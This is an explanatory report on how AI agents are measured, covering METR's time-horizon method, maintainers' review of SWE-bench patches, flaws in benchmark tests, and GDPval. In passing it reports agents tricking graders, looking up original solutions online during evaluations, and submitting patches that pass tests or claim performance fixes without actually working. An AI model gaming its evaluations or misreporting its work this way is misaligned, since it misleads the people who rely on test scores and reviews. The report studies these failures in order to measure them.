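# Task length and expert-rated quality in the work of AI agents

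## How task length and expert-rated quality are measured

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and software (a scaffold) that lets it take many steps towards a goal. Researchers measure what agents can do in two main ways. Some collect tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and record which tasks an agent completes according to a fixed check, usually a set of software tests. Others ask people with experience in the relevant occupation whether they would use the finished work, or whether it is as good as a professional's.

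A piece of work can pass a test of task completion and still be rated poorly by an expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that takes a skilled person about 56 minutes, which is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. Suppose an agent's script converts every file in the check correctly, but it is one enormous function without comments and quits with no error message whenever a field is missing. The script would count as a success on the test, but an engineer who had to maintain it would send it back.

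### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and most of his co-authors work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Their measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they work through it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR leaves out failed attempts, which matters because only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two harder sets of tasks in the original study. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that people often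 failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledges that counting the failures would make the measured lengths longer. If nobody has a usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and an automated grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. On a group of eight-hour machine-learning problems, for instance, the agent must match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. The pass mark can therefore be quite high, but it covers only what the grader measures. Reviewers at METR also look for runs in which the agent tricked the grader, and how they score those runs can change the horizon.

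The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures of each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the model's predicted chance of completing it. The quantities h and β belong to the model, and the fitting procedure picks the values that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The expression inside σ is the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length grows, and β sets how steeply they fall.

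Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, makes a convenient example. In a March 2026 analysis of its own modelling choices, METR gives the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the other figures in the analysis imply a β of roughly 0.6. With h rounded to 12 hours and natural logarithms, the formula gives these predictions:

| Task length | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
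|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.57 | 93% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0.66 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 24 hours | −0.42 | 40% |

Solving the formula for t at p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For this model, that is 12 hours × 0.099, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

The 80% horizon here is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap, of four to six times, for models from 2019 to 2025. Some of the widening probably comes from fitting a logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record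 strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Because both horizons come from the same two parameters, the 80% figure is a weak check on the 50% figure.

The formula also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount anywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. On this reading, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

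### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human 12 hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, which is its run length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. An agent that spends a whole night on a one-hour task has a long run length, but this isn't evidence that it can do long tasks. Completing many short tasks isn't evidence of this either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

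A model can also fail on tasks shorter than its horizon, though people commonly assume that all such work is safe to delegate. In the table above, the model fails one time in three on tasks a third as long as its horizon. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who delegates a two-hour task therefore needs to know which sort of task it is, and the horizon doesn't show that. Some work is also worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, as METR points out, and there are too few tasks available to measure a horizon at that level of reliability.

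A task's measured length depends on whose time is counted. The people METR hires start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the engineers who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" might therefore take only minutes for the person best placed to judge the result.

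Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. When METR applied the same method to both, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. By type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are a company's estimates about its own products, but they suggest that an agent with a horizon of many hours can still fail at shorter tasks.

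### Where horizons stand

METR has used three versions of its task collection, and horizons measured on different versions are not strictly comparable. The original collection, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) announced a second version in January 2026 with 228 tasks, 31 of which would take that long.

The shortage of long tasks makes the confidence intervals wide. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The second version reduced the top of that interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval is still very wide.

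*How to game the METR plot*, an early critical essay on the forum LessWrong, counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original collection, the range that the leading models crossed in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks. The curve fitted to its results gave a horizon of 59 minutes. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves produce the same exponential growth from model to model. That seems right and supports the trend, but it does much less to support the estimate for any single model, which one or two extra passes can shift considerably.

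Reasonable choices of method can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Its horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes already includes a correction from March 2026, when METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure and lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the tasks whose details are public reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Task lengths are also noisy, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, and METR thinks one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise gives 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. METR warns against relying on the noise-corrected figures, and most of these variations stay inside the published interval. Still, "12 hours" is probably best read as anything from several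 hours to a few days.

By May 2026, the models had reached the limit of what METR's task collection could reliably measure. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the third version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes far longer tasks than before, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information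 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that would take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Some of the increase from 12 hours in spring to a work week in autumn may also come from the new tasks, since changing the tasks was one of the main reasons estimates moved in January.

For its November update, METR used timed tasks and also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

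### Three ways for experts to rate the work

In that exercise the experts judged whether they could use the work. This is the idea behind an acceptance rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer would use or merge without further changes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a related standard at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

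Other studies compare the AI's work with a professional's to judge which is better. The result is a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is at least as good. GDPval, a test of professional deliverables, and the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects, both use such comparisons. The main score in the Remote Labor Index is called the automation rate. A third approach is to have raters score the work on a scale with several points, as researchers at MIT did for workplace writing and other text tasks.

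These three measures capture different things, so their results can differ widely for identical work. Suppose an engineer reviews ten scripts like the one in the opening example. She would use three as they are, five need a few minutes of repair, and two are worthless, so the acceptance rate is 30%. She then compares each script with one a professional wrote for the same job. Because the professionals also made small mistakes, she finds the agent's script at least as good in six cases, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Finally, she rates the scripts from 1 to 5, where 3 means "usable after small corrections", and eight of them, or 80%, get a 3 or better.

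An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the five near misses from the two worthless scripts. It also depends heavily on the reviewer's habits, so one can't tell whether 30% is bad without knowing how often the same reviewer rejects work by people. Comparing the agent's work with a professional's provides that human reference point, but it doesn't show whether either piece is good enough. The agent can tie with work that no client would pay for, and a loss may be narrow or total. A rating scale does separate near misses from worthless work, but somebody has to decide which score counts as good enough, one rater's 3 may be another's 4, and an average can hide the one error that makes a document unusable.

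### Two questions about length and quality

One way to study how task length relates to expert-rated quality is to compare models and see whether those with longer time horizons get better ratings from experts. Another is to compare tasks done by a single model and see whether its ratings fall as the tasks get longer.

Whether models with longer horizons get better ratings is a separate question from whether ratings depend on task length. Suppose experts accept 20% of an older model's work and 50% of the work of a newer model with a longer horizon, and each model's rate is the same on one-hour tasks as on twenty-hour tasks. The model with the longer horizon then gets better ratings, but task length has no effect. Ratings could also depend on task length but not on horizon, if two models with very different horizons were rated equally high on short tasks and equally low on long ones.

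In METR's formula, researchers use h to compare models and β to compare tasks. They can replace the test results in the formula with expert decisions, as they have done with software maintainers' decisions, and calculate a horizon for accepted work. But this only makes sense if acceptance falls as tasks get longer. If it doesn't, β is close to zero, the curve is flat, and there may be no task length at which it crosses 50%.

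## Software changes that pass tests but fail review

In open-source software, a contributor submits a patch (a set of edits to the code) as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for changes. This makes it easy to compare completion with expert-rated quality, because the same patch can go through an automated grader and then to a reviewer. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 made this comparison on a small scale, and a METR study of March 2026 made it on a larger one.

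### The slowdown puzzle and METR's first review

In a randomised trial that METR ran earlier in 2025, experienced developers working on large open-source projects were slower when they used AI tools. This seemed to conflict with the time horizons measured in the same period. Many tasks in the trial take a person about an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so it should have completed roughly half of such tasks without help. METR suspected that automated grading partly explained the discrepancy, since developers also need the documentation, tests and style to be right.

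To test this, METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, tried to resolve the same issues and submit pull requests. METR then ran the tests that the original developer had written for each change, which the agent had not been able to see. METR discarded several runs in which the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub.

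The agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. That is fairly close to the rate expected from its time horizon for tasks of this length, so the issues don't seem to have been unusually hard to program. METR staff then picked one run per task at random, reviewed 15 of them by hand, and found that none was fit to merge as it stood.

Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, though. Zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%, so this result alone can't show that test-passing patches are nearly always unusable. The faults METR recorded are more informative:

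| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or type declarations | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five faults. Excluding faults in the core function, which the hidden tests check, the patches that passed had about as many faults as those that failed. Passing the tests therefore indicated little about the rest of the work, although the comparison is very rough because one column has only four patches.

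One of the stdlib-js issues asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several codes. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent wrote its own code for counting characters, although the library already had a function for this, and added unnecessary type checks. It also neglected the tests and documentation and broke the formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. On an issue from the hypothesis repository, the agent left out a special case and failed two tests, and METR estimated that fixing the patch would take 20 minutes. The two patches are about equally far from being mergeable, although the grader counts only the first as a success.

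The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 patches. It averaged 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. METR made these estimates by comparing each patch with the human-written one, without asking the original developers, and calls them very rough.

Taken at face value, the repair times don't explain the slowdown. If a person needs 78 minutes to do a task from scratch and 42 to repair the agent's attempt, delegating the task saves 36 minutes. Delegating is slower only if writing instructions, waiting, reading unfamiliar code and finding what is wrong with it take more than 36 minutes in total. They may well take that long, but METR's review didn't measure this time. Developers in the trial also used AI as a tool while they worked, rather than handing over a whole issue and repairing the result. The review gives a good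 reason why an agent with an hour-long horizon might not save anyone an hour, but it doesn't establish why the developers lost time.

Zero may also be too low a figure for agents in general. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and testing that much other software lacks. The instructions told the agent to run the project's style checks but didn't mention documentation, so a better prompt might have prevented one common fault. Finally, the reviewers worked at METR, knew that an agent had written everything they reviewed, and had no equivalent human patches for comparison.

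### Maintainers judge 296 patches

The larger study, by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, dealt with several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. AI companies had cited this benchmark for years as a measure of coding ability. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. It passes if its patch satisfies the tests for the fix and breaks none of the tests for existing functions.

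METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on 95 issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The automated grader had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31, which METR used separately to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches.

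The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes with a reason. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It made two allowances for the agents, removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The second allowance matters because inadequate tests had been the most common fault in August among the patches that passed.

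METR also submitted 47 randomly chosen original human patches for the same issues. The projects had already merged all of them, so a perfectly consistent reviewer might have accepted every one, but the maintainers accepted 68%.

METR therefore reports each agent's acceptance rate as a share of the 68% rate for human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the agent scores 34 / 68, or 50%. The human patches all passed the automated grader, so the grader's scores need no adjustment. For its main results, METR also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

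On average, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 percentage points below the grader's (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points below without the adjustment for human patches. Together, the two figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human patches. METR concludes that about half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

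#### The rejected human patches

The maintainers turned down a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a reader might reasonably distrust their reviews. Some of these rejections came down to taste about details. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any patch above 80% as a success, so that small objections no longer mattered, the agents' scores were still only about half of the grader's.

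Dividing by 68% to correct for strictness assumes that maintainers reject about a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and accept no bad ones. If they accept some bad patches, the adjusted score overstates the agents' performance. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their project's history and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison.

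The baseline is also a small sample, and METR's error bars leave out its uncertainty. With 32 of 47 accepted, the 95% interval is roughly 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between tests and maintainers between about 16 and 29 points. The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error implies, but inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain all of it.

#### One attempt and no feedback

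The comparison with people is also unequal because each agent had a single attempt, while most human contributors revise their patches after a reviewer comments on them. METR's baseline used the final versions of the human patches. METR says it isn't claiming a basic limit on what agents can do, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the quality problems. (A later section examines revision after feedback as one of the remedies.) But the single attempt doesn't justify treating the benchmark score as a measure of finished work. The agents also had one attempt at the tests, and people usually take a 60% score to mean that the agent resolved 60% of the issues.

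#### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. The other two were that a patch broke other code or that it didn't fix the reported problem. Some of the patches that didn't fix the problem had passed every test, so the gap between test results and review decisions comes partly from functional failures that the tests missed, not just from disputes about style.

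Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without solving the issue. The acceptance rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

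A plain acceptance rate hides this progress, because an untidy fix and a broken one both count as rejections.

In METR's two studies, maintainers accepted around 40% of test-passing work in March, while METR's reviewers accepted none in August. Differences in the tasks probably explain some of this gap. The human patches in the SWE-bench sample used in March changed about 17 lines on average, while those in the August study changed more than 500, and a longer patch has more places to go wrong. But the two studies are weak evidence that acceptance falls as work gets longer, because the reviewers, the projects and most of the models also differed, and missing tests counted against the agent in August. METR says the results aren't strictly comparable.

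### Whether the gap is growing

Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster on the grader's measure than on the maintainers' measure (standard error 5.5). This difference is significant only at the 10% level and depends heavily on which results are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap between the two measures appeared to widen in Sphinx and pytest and to narrow in scikit-learn.

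Even if the gap really widened, test-passing patches didn't necessarily get worse. The simplest reading of the trend is that agents passed more tests while maintainers kept rejecting a similar share of the patches that passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 66%. If maintainers had accepted both models' test-passing patches at 58% of the human rate, the gap would have been 42% of each model's pass rate. It would have grown from 13 points to 28 over about 15 months, or by 12 points a year, which is slightly more than METR observed.

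Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared a rising line with simpler descriptions of the five acceptance rates by predicting each model's rate from the other four. A flat line predicted best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for the rising line.

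Five data points seem far too few to support this. The two errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points, which are nearly the same, and a flat line has an advantage with so little data because it has fewer parameters to estimate. GPT-5's poor code quality also lowers the later part of the series, and the acceptance rate doesn't capture the shift from broken patches to merely untidy ones. In a forum discussion of the post, also titled *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one reader objected that the data stop just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality. The post acknowledges that this may have happened but notes that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for those models. This lack of evidence is a fair complaint against both sides of the argument.

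### Time horizons under maintainer review

METR also converted its results into time horizons, using the curve from the previous section. Engineers had already sorted the SWE-bench issues by how long a fix would take, in ranges such as 15 minutes to one hour. METR took the geometric mean of each range, which is 30 minutes in this example, as the task length. It then fitted two curves for each model, one to the grader's passes and failures and another to the maintainers' decisions. These are the task lengths at which each curve crosses 50%:

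| Model | Horizon under the automated grader | Horizon under maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon drops from about 50 minutes under the grader to about 8 when maintainers judge the work. METR describes the grader's figure as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. All five models have shorter horizons when judged by maintainers, and their ranking also changes. GPT-5 ranks second under the grader but ties for last under maintainers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released more than a year earlier.

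METR is confident that the maintainers' horizons are shorter, but puts much less weight on the exact lengths. A fit can locate the 50% point well only if the tasks lie on both sides of it. The issues in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow span of lengths, so METR often had to extend the curve beyond the tasks it had. Where a curve is shallow, changing a few decisions can move the 50% point a long way. The average difference between the two sets of horizons is 27.5 minutes (METR's chart gives the unit as hours, which must be a slip), and its 95% interval runs from about 20 minutes to more than four hours. The interval excludes zero, so the direction is secure, but it is too wide to support a multiplier of seven.

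The evidence for a difference in trend is weaker still. METR estimated how much the horizon's doubling time differs between the two measures, but the interval ran from −158 to +2 months, which METR considers so wide that it is hard to take seriously.

METR describes fitting the curve behind the 8-minute figure to the maintainers' decisions and mentions no adjustment for the human baseline. If there was none, the 50% line is a strict standard, because maintainers accepted only 68% of people's own patches. A milder test would be the task length at which maintainers accept the agent's work half as often as a person's, or 34% of the time. METR doesn't state how steep the maintainers' curve is. With a slope (β) of 0.6, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, the 8 minutes would become about 24, and with a β of 1 it would become about 16. Both figures are well short of 50 minutes, but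 part of the sevenfold difference may come from how strict the maintainers were with everyone.

Dividing another model's published horizon by seven is not a sound way to estimate its horizon for mergeable work. GPT-5 has a horizon of over two hours on METR's usual tasks, compared with 39 minutes on the tasks here under an automated grader. The two collections contain different tasks, and METR estimated their lengths differently, so there is no reason to expect that requiring mergeable work would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both.

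### Faults in the tests

SWE-bench Verified fell out of favour shortly before METR published its results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the issue description for 59.4% of them.

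Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests check for details that the description never mentions. For example, the tests for one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a new function named "get_annotation". The description doesn't give that name, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One description from the mathematics library sympy, for instance, covers only one bug fix, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs.

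METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It tried to check this with the 31 failed patches, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one of 27 issues. Those patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. The OpenAI audit suggests a higher error rate. It found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 issues, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

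Suppose the agents wrote a functionally correct patch for every flawed issue, the tests wrongly failed all of them, and maintainers would have accepted these patches as often as those that passed. The agents' acceptance rate would then rise by about 6 points, or 9 after the adjustment for human patches, and METR's 24-point gap would shrink to about 15. This is a rather extreme case, though it assumes that the three projects METR used are no worse affected than the rest. Faulty tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

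The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for certain tasks. These models are newer than the ones METR studied, although older ones may have seen answers too. Memorised answers inflate test scores, but they probably don't explain the gap, because a patch copied from memory would resemble the one maintainers originally merged and should also do well in review.

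OpenAI recommended a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. Some have the opposite flaw, with tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks. METR's maintainers found the same kind of failure when a patch passed every test without solving the issue.

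METR also used runs from before Epoch AI's February 2026 scaffold upgrade, which raised scores significantly. METR guesses that a weaker scaffold lowers the grader's scores and the maintainers' about equally. If so, the study understates what its five models could do but represents the gap between the two sets of scores fairly.

### Newer models and real pull requests

No one appears to have tested 2026 models with METR's design, in which maintainers read unlabelled patches from people and AIs. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what a patch needed before they would merge it. A patch that misses any requirement marked as a "blocker"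 scores zero. Otherwise, its score also reflects less important qualities such as readability.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch fails review.

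Lu and colleagues made the tasks harder by raising the standard for quality, and the patches are smaller than in some benchmarks that agents find easier. This shows that a short task can be hard for an agent when the standard is exacting. But FrontierCode is limited evidence on whether the gap METR found has closed. Tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria, so no maintainer reads the patch. Cognition also reports no score for ordinary human contributors, and the decisions of METR's maintainers showed that such a score can be well below 100%. The hardest tasks are hard by design, so 13.4% isn't an estimate of how often a maintainer would accept an agent's everyday work. The benchmark has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run that looked up the solution online, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version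 2.0.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71% of 33,596 GitHub pull requests by coding agents had been merged, slightly above the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted human patches. But the rate for GitHub's Copilot agent was only 43%. Pull requests that weren't merged tended to change more lines and files, which is consistent with larger pieces of work being harder to get accepted, although the number of lines is a poor measure of how long the work would take a person.

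These merge rates measure something quite different from METR's. A developer can discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, or ask the agent to revise its work afterwards. Projects also vary in how closely they review pull requests. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to make software faster, and found that 57% of agents' and 65% of people's were merged. Among those merged, the median time to merge was 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Two minutes leaves little time for review, so many of the agents' merges probably reflect a developer's trust in their own agent more than an expert judgment of the code.

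*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. At the time of the merge, the agent pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, so a careful reviewer might not have caught them. The agent that wrote the original change also made the fix in about 70% of cases.

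Merging doesn't prove that code does what it should, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to fix a performance problem, and found that nine made no significant improvement or made the code slower. Of the 28 patches that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests couldn't have shown whether the fix worked. Maintainers' decisions are a better guide to usefulness than a benchmark's tests, but good performance measurements would have revealed the failed fixes that maintainers missed here.

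Some evidence suggests that the quality problems have practical consequences. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents tried to resolve a second issue on top of an earlier patch written by either a person or an agent. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, starting from an agent's patch lowered the success rate more often than starting from a person's. Standard measures of code complexity did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign was that the agents' patches had subtly changed how the program behaved. The experiment covered only one further change, so it can't show whether the harm accumulates over a long project. It also didn't test human developers building on the agents' code.

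How much agents differ from people also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents on real projects and found that they differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. METR's maintainers also saw that GPT-5 and the Anthropic models wrote code of quite different quality, although the models passed the tests at similar rates.

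## Professional deliverables compared with experts' work: GDPval

When a maintainer merges a patch, the work was clearly good enough. Most other office work has no comparable sign of quality, so researchers often ask experts whether the AI's work is as good as a professional's. OpenAI did this for 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors and order clerks, in a benchmark called GDPval. It introduced the benchmark in September 2025 in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. The name comes from gross domestic product, which OpenAI used to decide which kinds of work to include.

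### How OpenAI built the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. For each sector, it includes the four or five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the professional's own finished document, spreadsheet, drawing or video. Other experts reviewed each task about five times to check that it was realistic and that a colleague could do it with the information provided. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the human-graded results come from these 220 public tasks.

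Patwardhan and colleagues report that the average task takes an expert 7 hours, but a few very long tasks raise this average. Half of the public tasks take 5 hours or less, a quarter take under 2.5 hours, and the longest takes 100 hours. The average for the public tasks is uncertain because the paper gives two figures, 9.5 hours in a summary of the tasks and 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in an analysis of costs.

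GDPval also measures task length differently from METR. GDPval's task writers reported how long the work takes them, and reviewers corrected obvious errors, whereas METR times people who are new to a task and can be many times slower. A seven-hour GDPval task might therefore be considerably longer by METR's measure.

### One task from brief to verdict

One task on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 *GDPval* poster is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge has to write a standard operating procedure for booking these stays, as a PDF that will be the whole team's official reference. One Word file lists the booking steps and another contains screenshots. The PDF has to include every step and system involved, use the screenshots as a guide, carry professional branding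 and work in print and on screen.

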